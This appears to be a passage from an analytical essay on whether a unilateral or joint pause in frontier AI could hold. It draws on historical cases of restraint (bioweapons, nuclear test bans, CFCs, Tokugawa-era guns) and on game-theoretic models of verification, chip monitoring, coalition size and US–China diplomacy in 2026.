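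Sometime between 1969 and 1971, the Soviet government decided to build a much larger programme that would use genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more useful as weapons, although the treaty gave the impression that it had copied American restraint. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which passed for a civilian organisation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons* puts the staff at 25,000 to 32,000 at its peak, about half of them working on cures and antidotes.

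It is much less clear whether this was a response to the American withdrawal. The Maryland slides list the chance of a unilateral advantage as one of the Soviet motives. But *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) lists six factors behind the decision, and the American withdrawal is not one of them. The older Soviet programme, begun in 1928, had stagnated by the late 1960s, and some commanders thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Soviet biology was also far behind the West's, because the state had suppressed genetics for decades. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with access to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, wanted money to catch up, and he knew the leadership would pay for weapons more readily than for medicines. He probably argued that the Americans would soon use genetic engineering to make new germs for war. General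 Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, had good reason to agree.

The case for a Soviet programme was stronger if the Americans still had one, and Soviet scientists were told that they did. Every former weapons scientist whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended briefings where the KGB, the Soviet security service, said that the United States was continuing in secret. Soviet officials toured the former American laboratories in August 1972, but the health minister complained that the visit was superficial. In Zilinskas's view, the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme had ended, but they did not necessarily tell the decision-makers. So some officials may have seen a chance to get ahead while others believed they were keeping up. If the United States had kept its programme, Ovchinnikov's argument would have been easier to make, and the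 Soviet Union probably would not have built less.

American intelligence had meanwhile been working against Nixon's policy. Since the mid-1960s it had used double agents to mislead the Soviet Union about American weapons, and after November 1969 it also had them claim falsely that the United States still had a covert biological weapons programme. The deception continued until mid-1971. The Maryland slides call it "inconceivably stupid", but they also report that the available Politburo documents never mention it and that no former Soviet scientist had heard of it.

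Other countries could not check whether the Soviet Union was complying with the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, and other countries had no right to inspect the site. The deception lasted until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992, but under Vladimir Putin the Russian government went back to denying it.

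The United States lost surprisingly little from a breach on this scale. According to the University of Maryland slides, the Soviet Union never completed a long-range missile to carry the germs. It had cluster bombs, and spray tanks for about twenty medium-range bombers. All the agents it stockpiled came from the older programme, and the engineered ones were ready only by 1990, when the state was falling apart. The programme was still dangerous, because the older agents included smallpox, which would have spread beyond the country it was aimed at.

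### Nuclear tests

The Soviet Union moved first to halt nuclear testing, announcing in March 1958 that it would stop if the United States and Britain did the same. It had just finished a long series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one, so it gave up little by making the offer, and the offer was weak evidence of its intentions. The United States and Britain kept testing through the summer, and the Soviet Union resumed in the autumn. But by then President Dwight Eisenhower had offered to suspend American tests for a year while the three countries negotiated a ban. All three had stopped by early November.

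This moratorium lasted until September 1961 without a treaty. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Department told the new president, John F. Kennedy, that the moratorium delayed weapons development and endangered national security. Kennedy and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, were reluctant to end it.

Negotiations for a permanent ban kept stalling over inspections. Distant instruments could detect an explosion in the air, but it was harder to tell a small underground one from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that Soviet leaders had a reason to refuse, because they had vastly exaggerated how many nuclear weapons they could deliver and inspectors might have found out.

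On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing, and it carried out more than fifty tests in about two months, including the largest explosion ever made. It must have prepared for them during the talks. The United States resumed underground tests the same month but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until the following April, so it lost several months by keeping to the moratorium. Kennedy said in March 1962 that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. More nuclear tests took place that year than in any other, so the moratorium had only postponed some of the tests it had prevented.

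Opponents of a lone pause can fairly cite this as an example of a rival preparing in secret. It is weaker evidence that rivals never respond to a pause, since all three countries had held back for almost three years. The National Security Archive (2003) points out that there was pressure to test on both sides. France, which had never joined the moratorium, had also exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

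The countries eventually agreed on a narrower ban. In September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed to stop only atmospheric tests. According to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, this would have needed no inspections, but the Soviet Union, which had just resumed such tests, insisted on a complete ban. In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. By then the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was more willing to deal, after the Cuban missile crisis had brought both countries close to war. On 5 August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

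The Limited Test Ban Treaty left the superpowers free to test underground, and they did for decades. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit their arms race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. The treaty also greatly reduced radioactive fallout. Compliance was imperfect. In 1970, an American underground test called Baneberry threw a cloud of radioactive dust 8,000 feet into the air. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes a "gentlemen's agreement" between the two governments not to accuse each other publicly over such leaks.

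France and China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and kept testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The three original signatories, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, did not resume atmospheric testing. They could keep to the ban because they could still test underground and were far ahead of France and China.

### Aerosol sprays

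In the 1970s scientists began to understand that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. These gases were then common in spray cans and refrigerators. EarthSky reports that Sweden became the first country to ban CFC sprays, in January 1978. The United States, a far larger producer, followed in March.

The American ban covered CFC propellants, the gases that push a product out of an aerosol can, in uses that regulators judged non-essential, such as deodorants and hair sprays. It took effect in steps between October 1978 and April 1979. According to the consumer safety agency CPSC, the ban would affect between a third and a half of the 2.4 billion aerosol cans Americans bought each year. Most of the other cans already used different propellants, so manufacturers knew what to switch to. Refrigerators, air conditioners and plastic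 foams could still use CFCs because substitutes were harder to find.

No rival gained much from the American CFC ban. Continuing to use CFCs in hair spray did not make France more powerful, and American companies could sell hair spray without them. The harm also grew with each tonne released. In the terms of the earlier payoff table, each adopter added its own share of the harm, so the American ban protected some ozone even if no other country followed.

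A few countries followed the United States. Canada and Norway restricted CFC sprays, and the European Community capped its capacity to make the chemicals and required a 30 per cent cut in their use in aerosols, well short of the American ban. Other uses of CFCs kept growing, and world production began to rise again in the 1980s.

Nine years after the American ban, the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's timeline, *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). They promised to cut certain CFCs to half of their 1986 level by 1998, and later agreements strengthened the treaty. Compliance was comparatively easy to check because a small number of companies made most of the chemicals and scientists could measure the gases in the air.

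The American example helped partly because a company that has to obey a ban at home gains if its foreign competitors have to obey one too. Models of two rivals usually leave this out. The chemical company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, first opposed regulation and then backed the Montreal Protocol. The Rapid Transition Alliance attributes this partly to the 1978 ban, which had encouraged companies to develop alternatives that DuPont could now hope to sell in Europe.

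Two facts weaken this explanation. DuPont largely stopped looking for new substitutes in the early 1980s, when further regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed only as a treaty came closer. Then, in 1985, scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments that had ignored the American example for seven years now had visible damage to respond to, and it is hard to say how far they would have gone without that discovery.

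### Guns in Japan

Japan seems the closest example of a country giving up a powerful weapon for good. Noel Perrin, a professor of English, told the story in a 1979 book that arms control writers still use. According to Kirkus Reviews (1979), the Japanese learned to make excellent guns in the sixteenth century, then abandoned them after 1637 for more than two hundred years. Perrin thought this proved that a society can give up a technology. Watt (1979), in *A Giant Step Back*, enjoyed the story but could not see how it proved Perrin's further claim that a prosperous society can do without economic growth.

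Historians of Japan have a more basic objection, that the Japanese did not give up their guns. Enomoto (2018) collects their evidence in *Giving Up the Gun*, an article that borrows Perrin's title. In the main parts of Kumamoto, one of the domains into which Japan was divided, villagers owned 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 hunting guns in 1745 and 586 by 1836. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers owned more than 1,000 guns and the warrior class only 200. In practice, a famous 1588 order to disarm the peasants mostly restricted who could carry swords, which marked a man's class.

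The use of guns against people did largely disappear. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1867, had ended a century of civil war and punished private violence severely. An ordinance of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village whose people used bows, spears or guns in a dispute over land or water. Lords and villagers also seem to have had an informal understanding that villagers in an uprising might fire guns to signal to one another, but neither side would shoot at the other. A lord who broke it could lose his standing with the people he governed. The main exception was the uprising of 1637–38, in which both sides shot to kill. Even then, the next lord of one rebel district returned the survivors' confiscated guns.

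Both groups therefore restrained themselves while staying armed. Each could also see what the other was doing, since villages decided who could have a gun and domains kept registers. This is more like the repeated games in the earlier sections than a ban.

Japan's weapons did fall behind those of other countries. Its rulers had no wars to fight and very little foreign trade, so they had few reasons to pay for better weapons, and orders for new guns fell in the later seventeenth century. When the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four warships in 1853 to demand that Japan open its ports, the shogun's government could not stop him, and it signed a treaty the next year. But Japan lacked modern artillery and steamships, and more matchlock guns would not have made up for that. China is not said to have given up guns, yet Britain defeated it in 1842. After the treaty with Perry, Japan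 rearmed fast enough to keep its independence and to defeat Russia in 1905.

### Why some restraint cost more

| Given up | Expected loss | What rivals did | Could anyone check? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, US, 1969 | Small | Soviet Union signed a ban and secretly expanded | No | Defection in 1989, admission in 1992 |
| Nuclear tests, three powers, 1958 | Large, said the US military | Held back, until the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 | In the air, but not reliably underground | Partial ban in 1963 |
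| CFCs in most sprays, US, 1978 | Small | A few matched it, others did less | Mostly | Joint cuts agreed in 1987 |
| Guns in war, Japan, from the 1630s | Small while peace lasted | Western states kept improving theirs | Inside Japan | Foreign warships in 1853 |

A rival can cheat more easily if a technology is easy to hide, and the harm depends on the technology's military value. The Soviet Union could hide its biological weapons, but they gave it little that its nuclear weapons did not. It could not hide nuclear tests in the atmosphere, so the Americans knew at once that the moratorium was over. The most dangerous case would be a decisive weapon that a rival can build in secret. People who oppose a unilateral halt to AI fear this case, but none of these examples fits it.

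Restraint lasted when countries and companies had a substitute for what they gave up. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing left the military with no way to test a bomb and collapsed within three years, whereas the 1963 treaty allowed underground tests and still holds. The United States could do without biological weapons because it had nuclear ones, and hair spray companies could switch to another gas. But substitutes also limit what a ban achieves. The arms race continued through underground testing, and companies kept using CFCs in refrigerators. For an AI company that stops training stronger models, the nearest substitute is to improve and sell the ones it has. That would protect its income for a while but would not help much if a rival's new model were far better.

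An ocean and strict limits on trade kept Japan's foreign rivals away for more than two centuries, so the growing gap in weapons did no harm until they arrived. No AI developer has that protection. American and Chinese AI companies are months apart in capability and sell to many of the same customers.

The evidence that rivals copy a first move is mixed. Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear tests about five months after the Soviet announcement of March 1958, but public alarm about fallout was also pushing him to do so. The Soviet Union signed the biological weapons treaty less than three years after Nixon's decision, but broke it. Most CFC producers waited nine years. A first move may start talks or give companies at home a reason to want a treaty, but the example wasn't enough by itself in any of these cases.

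### Technologies that few countries pursued

Less dramatic restraint than in these cases may be common. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that people worried about AI too readily assume that nobody can slow it down, although societies often hold back valuable technologies. Grace's examples include nuclear power, gene drives (which spread an altered gene through a wild population), geoengineering and much medical research. American regulators stopped human trials of vaccines against one group of bacteria for almost thirty years, although the bacteria kill around half a million people a year. Almost no country has tried to improve its population by editing the genes of embryos, even though no treaty among the major powers forbids it. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of two babies, his own government imprisoned him.

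In notes on the essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Matuschak highlights its point that AI researchers are ambitious enough to try to create something like a god, but dismiss a slowdown because coordinating people seems hard.

Most of these technologies, however, promised no decisive advantage to the country that went ahead with them. A country that edited embryos would wait twenty years for the first adults. A nuclear power station makes the same electricity as a coal-fired one, and a vaccine that one country delays can still be developed in another and imported. Giving these technologies up deprived people of benefits, sometimes very large ones, but did not leave them at a rival's mercy. In the earlier notation, *b* was large and *a* was small. For frontier AI, many people expect the reverse, or expect both to be large.

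People who see a technology as a weapon can view it very differently from those who don't, as happened in molecular biology. In 1974, leading scientists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that combined the genes of different organisms. Researchers largely complied until new safety rules allowed them to resume. During those years, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat to use genetic engineering for war.

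Grace answers the reply with the reasoning behind the assurance game, which is that an AI likely to destroy its builder gives the builder no advantage. The history of embryos or vaccines cannot settle how likely an AI is to destroy its builder.

A few countries have given up weapons of the highest military value. Sweden ended its work towards a nuclear bomb in the 1960s, and South Africa dismantled six finished ones around 1990. But Sweden could reasonably hope for American help in a war with the Soviet Union. South Africa's government was preparing to give up power and no longer faced the threats for which it had built its bombs. Neither country was competing to be the strongest power, and the countries competing for that position kept their arsenals. The United States and China have no stronger ally to protect them if they fall behind in AI.

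Such lists have another weakness, which is that people choose the examples to make a point. Supporters of restraint cite the Montreal Protocol, and opponents cite Biopreparat. Writers seldom mention that European powers gave up poison gas shells in a declaration of 1899, and that both sides fired them in the First World War. Historians may also be missing many quiet decisions to leave a technology alone, because a technology that nobody built leaves few records. We cannot estimate the probability that China would follow an American pause, or that Google would follow Anthropic, from four cases, two of which involve the same pair of superpowers.

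These cases are more useful as warnings about particular mistakes. A government that stops should not assume that its rival will believe it, especially if the rival's scientists and generals get funding by claiming that the work continues. It also should not rely on detecting a breach. Biopreparat hid inside a real civilian industry, and a data centre that trains a dangerous model can look much like one that serves customers. The success with CFCs depended on harm that grew slowly and became visible while there was still time to act. If AI does damage in stages, a serious but limited accident might bring governments together, as the discovery of the ozone hole did in 1985. If the first major failure leaves no chance to recover, governments will not get such a warning.

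## When a joint ban can be checked and kept

Inspections can make a joint ban work even between rivals who would each gain by cheating, but only if the side that discovers a breach still has time to respond. When the Soviet Union resumed nuclear tests in 1961, the United States knew at once but took almost eight months to resume its own atmospheric tests. Gan calculates how much response time two countries would need during a pause in frontier AI, and how much monitoring they would be willing to pay for.

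### How much monitoring deters cheating

In Gan's example, a leader and a follower agree to stop making their AI more capable while they continue their safety research. Either can then break the agreement in secret. The payoffs are the same for both:

| Outcome for one country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances in secret and its rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
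| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

Without inspections, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Advancing is worth 0.7 more than pausing if the rival pauses, and 0.4 more if the rival advances.

To derive the payoffs, Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control is worth another 4. The two countries split the value of control evenly unless one advances secretly without being caught and takes all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. Joint restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful secret advance is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that makes it. These values are illustrative, and Gan says that no evidence guides the figures for survival and control.

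A country that discovers a rival's secret advance in time can restart its own programme, which leaves the cheat with 1.0 instead of 3.2. The threat to restart is credible because the country would get 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting. If *P* is the chance of discovery in time, a cheat can expect 1.0 × *P* + 3.2 × (1 − *P*). Cheating is no better than keeping the agreement, which is worth 2.5, if *P* is at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 per cent.

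To turn this into an amount of monitoring, let *m* be the average number of discoveries per month while a rival is cheating, and *w* the number of months in which a discovery still helps. The chance of at least one discovery in that time is 1 − e^(−*mw*), which reaches 32 per cent when:

*m* = 0.383 ÷ *w*

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader, so *w* is 12 and the lowest monitoring rate that deters the follower from cheating is 0.032 per month. At that rate, inspectors would take about 31 months on average to detect cheating.

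The most monitoring that both countries would accept depends on what they gain from the agreement. Joint restraint is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, and in the main example each unit of *m* lowers each country's payoff by 27. Neither will therefore accept more monitoring than 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056. An agreement is possible if the least monitoring that deters cheating is below this maximum, which requires a *w* of at least 6.9 months.

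A 32 per cent chance of discovery is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but a country that cheated would still go undetected 68 per cent of the time. Cutting this to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring, which at the start of the pause would cost 5.2, far more than the 1.5 the agreement is worth. Even with inspections, both countries do better by racing if each expects the other to cheat.

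### Why the agreement weakens with time

In Gan's model, the capability gap between the two countries stays the same during the pause, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. The later the follower cheats, the more chips it has to close that gap and the less time the leader has to respond.

| Months into the pause | Months to respond | Least monitoring that deters | Value of restraint after paying for it |
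|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The agreement holds until month 18.9, when the time to respond falls to 6.9 months. After that, monitoring strong enough to deter cheating would leave both countries with a payoff below the 1.0 they could get by racing.

If monitoring costs half as much, 3.4 months is enough time to respond, and the agreement holds until month 31.8. Deterrence does not fail then, but the calculation stops applying, because Gan assumes a 36-month pause and the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating country could overtake it. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries cannot reach an agreement. If a country needs two months to restart its programme after discovering a breach, the agreement ends at month 10.9 instead of 18.9.

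The United States and China may be closer in research speed than the countries in this example. The earlier estimate from their computing power put China's own research at 33 to 38 per cent of American speed, compared with 13 per cent in Gan's main case. Gan also tests higher speeds, and the agreement then holds for only 8.0 months at 27 per cent and 2.5 months at 42 per cent. With equal computing power, the leader and follower could agree only if monitoring were cheaper.

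Growing computing power shortens the agreement, so a cap on the production of new chips should lengthen it. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. Gan also suggests requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research and verifying that they do. In the example, this lowers the chance of catastrophe under joint restraint from 10 to 6.8 per cent, which makes the agreement more valuable and extends it to month 25.5.

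A very dangerous race can make the threat to restart less credible. When Gan replaces the 40 per cent chance of catastrophe with the 80 per cent from the full model, a leader that discovered a breach early in the pause would rather keep waiting than join the race, so no amount of monitoring can deter the follower at that stage. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race easier to survive, and the threat becomes credible after about six months. The agreement can then hold only until month 10.4.

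All these dates depend on the assumption that a country loses something important as soon as its rival overtakes it. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and still finishes first. Cheating therefore benefits the follower only if it can use a temporary lead, for instance to disable the leader's computers before the pause ends.

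Even a pause that both countries keep may not remove much of the danger. Gan's figure of 7 per cent for the risk after a 24-month joint pause rises to 79 per cent if the first country to finish cannot end the danger from the other. This is because the follower must still go through its own dangerous period, with safety research that Gan assumes is half as productive as the leader's. Shared safety knowledge would help. If only the leader pauses and cannot end the danger from the follower, the risk falls from 94 to 47 per cent when the follower adopts half of what the leader learns about safety. How each country restarts may therefore be the more important question, and an agreement that only stops development doesn't address it.

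### Inspections that reveal too much

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that what inspectors learn is often the bigger problem. Inspections thorough enough to prove that a state is complying may also show its rival where to attack or how weak the state's forces are. If the rival would gain more by using this information than by keeping the agreement, the state cannot safely let inspectors in. Their model implies that without this problem, two states could always find a level of inspection that made an agreement possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

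A state can resist inspections even when it has little to hide. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. Other countries concluded that the programmes continued, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without them. The powers still managed to limit large warships, which spies could count from outside. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

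The effect on Gan's example could be large. Suppose each country loses a further 0.5 because inspectors see its secrets, whether or not anyone cheats. The agreement is then worth only 1.0 more than a race before the countries pay for monitoring, and they need 10.3 months to respond instead of 6.9. The agreement would end before month 6. If the loss were more than 0.64, neither country would sign.

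AI data centres are a hard case by Coe and Vaynman's criteria. The same chips can be used to train a new model, answer customers' questions or plan a military operation, and an inspector who can tell these uses apart may also learn how to steal a model's weights. The problem is worse for a closed state than for one where private companies own the sites and newspapers already report on them. China might therefore have more to lose from inspections than the United States, even if both kept the agreement.

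Engineers are looking for ways to prove compliance while revealing less. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method for recording what goes into and out of a data centre, so that the operator can show that no undeclared work ran there. The method does not need a processor that both sides trust. This is useful because a device one government supplied to check another's data centre could also spy on it. However, the method works only at sites the inspectors already know about.

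### Finding hidden chips

For a limit on computing power to work, inspectors have to watch the chips they know about, follow new ones from the factory, and find any that a country has hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight sets of proposals for doing this in *How to Catch a GPU*. They think inspectors could manage the known chips, if necessary by cutting the power to a whole site. Following new chips also looks feasible because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them, and three companies make the memory.

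Hidden chips are the hardest part of checking a joint ban. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest but would still miss roughly a million.

Satellites can find large data centres. One with computing power equal to 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a country actively hides its sites, inspectors cannot rule out even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They note that the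 10,000 figure rests on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Whether a hidden site matters depends on how much computing the agreement allows. Several proposals would ban any training run that uses more than a certain number of arithmetic operations. The strictest of them, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, puts the limit at 10^24. Others choose 10^25 or 10^27. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a hidden site would reach each limit in roughly this time:

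| Hidden chips (H100 equivalents) | Limit of 10^24 | Limit of 10^25 | Limit of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 4 weeks | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 weeks | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Inspectors could enforce the loosest limit with satellites, unless a country managed to hide a very large site. Under the strictest limit, chips in a building that looks like a supermarket could break the agreement within a month. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s together outside a monitored site. Sixteen would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. A loose limit is easier to check but permits much more powerful models. Developers also learn to get more from the same computing power each year, so any limit has to come down over time to keep models from getting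 stronger, which makes it harder to enforce.

Governments could slow this down by also restricting research on better algorithms. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) reviews 28 ways to check or support such a ban. Small experiments would be nearly impossible to find. Scher cites an analysis which found that developers had worked out about half of the innovations behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. But ideas that succeed in small tests often fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need more chips, which are easier to detect.

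People may be easier to watch than experiments. Scher estimates that the most important researchers number in the thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors could interview them, work permanently inside the main companies, and reward whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does when it pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, mainly because most people and investors obey the law. Watching people would work less well once AI systems do most of the research, because a government can secretly copy a program far more easily than recruit a thousand scientists.

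### How many sides have to join

Other countries could also continue during a pause by the United States and China. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1973) studied choices in which many people face the same temptation. Ice hockey players, for example, would not wear helmets while others went without, though some said they would gladly obey a rule requiring everyone to wear one. For such cases, Schelling defined *k* as the size of the smallest group whose members gain by holding back together even if nobody else does.

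Suppose ten countries can each adopt a technology that is worth 2 to the adopter but does 0.5 of harm to every country, including the adopter. Each country is better off adopting whatever the others do, because adopting brings it 2 and adds only 0.5 to the harm it suffers. Yet if all ten adopt, each ends up with 2 − 5 = −3.

| Countries abstaining | Payoff to an abstainer | Payoff to an adopter |
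|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −3 |
| 4 | −3 | −1 |
| 5 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −2 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0 | – |

Each abstainer gives up 2 and spares every country 0.5. Four abstainers only break even, so *k* is five. The five outsiders do much better than the five members, but the members still prefer −2.5 to the −3 they would get if everyone adopted.

A joint ban needs more members when outsiders gain a relative advantage. If competition from all outsiders together lowers each abstainer's payoff by a further 0.5, the ban needs six countries. If each outsider lowers it by 0.5, the ban needs eight out of ten countries, or thirteen out of twenty. Schelling made a similar point about whaling. If enough ships hunt without limit, no group of whalers can gain by holding back, so the number of ships outside the agreement matters more than the number inside it.

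A group of five may be more stable than a larger one. If one country leaves, the other four no longer gain by abstaining. If they then stop abstaining, the country that left gets −3 instead of −2.5. In a group of six, a country that leaves can expect the other five to keep abstaining, and its payoff rises from −2 to −0.5. Voluntary agreements may therefore stop growing once they are just large enough to be worth joining.

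Countries differ far more in AI than they do in this example. Schelling suggests that someone with twice the usual influence and twice the usual exposure to others can count as two people. By that method, the United States and China would each count as many countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Two countries may therefore be enough to start a joint ban but too few to sustain it for long.

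### Changing what outsiders gain

An outsider in the ten-country example gains 1.5 by adopting, so a penalty of more than 1.5 would persuade it to join. Scher and colleagues propose economic sanctions and visa bans, among other measures. Sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, so each country would rather let the others impose them. Sanctions work best when the members buy much of what the outsider sells. But a government that believes AI will make it dominant may accept the losses.

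Members could instead pay outsiders to join. Suppose five countries abstain, and each gains 0.5 if a sixth does too. The sixth gives up 1.5 by abstaining, so if the five each paid it 0.31, or 1.55 in total, all six would be better off. In practice, the payment might be protection or access to AI for permitted uses, which Scher and colleagues would offer to members. But rewarding outsiders for joining gives countries a reason to stay out until they are paid. Giving them chips or advanced models also makes them stronger if they later leave.

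Export controls reduce what an outsider can gain. If they halved the value of adopting from 2 to 1, a penalty of just over 0.5 would be enough. Between two rivals, they also slow the follower, which gives the leader longer to respond to a breach. But they encourage other countries to build their own chip factories, and inspectors can track new chips only because there are so few factories now. They also make it harder to reach an agreement. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, reports that Chinese experts see American talk of a slowdown as a way to hold China back. It points out that Amodei called for a slower pace and tighter chip controls in the same essay.

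The most forceful option is sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state close to dominating the others through AI should expect them to disable its project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. This deterrent needs no treaty because each state acts out of fear for its own security.

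In Gan's example, if sabotage left a cheat with a payoff of 0 instead of the 1.0 it gets from a race, a 22 per cent chance of discovery would be enough to deter it, down from 32 per cent. The countries would then need only 4.4 months to respond. But a government would have to find the data centre before it could bomb it, and would carry out the threat only if it expected to do better than by restarting its own programme. An attack on a nuclear-armed country could also start a war.

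A mistake would do far more harm if governments responded by attacking than if they could only resume development. Gan assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. If the chance of a false alarm were 1 per cent each month, and a government attacked after every one, the chance of an unprovoked attack within 18 months would be about 17 per cent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to reduce such dangers by making clear in advance what would provoke an attack and by building data centres far from cities.

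### What governments have agreed by December 2026

The United States and China have agreed to talk about advanced AI but not to slow its development. The dialogue dates from Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said both leaders had accepted the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". But the Chinese government's announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers only to AI.

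Their leaders describe the danger differently. Donald Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Xi's statement does not commit China to a pause. Asked about the American debate over a slowdown, the Chinese Foreign Ministry criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for open and inclusive development. Ma Jihua, one of the experts in Qi's article, said companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running".

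In November the two presidents met again in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how this will work. The agreement would be very hard to verify, because an inspector would have to see how the other side's commanders reach their decisions, which is the kind of secret that Coe and Vaynman expect states to protect. The incident channel requires much less of both sides. It could help them avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but neither side can use it to find out whether the other is training a stronger model.

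Smaller powers have agreed to more in writing. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so even a strict version would have left out much of frontier AI development.

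Britain hopes to bring in the two largest powers through the G20, to which both belong. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the group to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to his office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, but that principle does not specify what inspectors should count.

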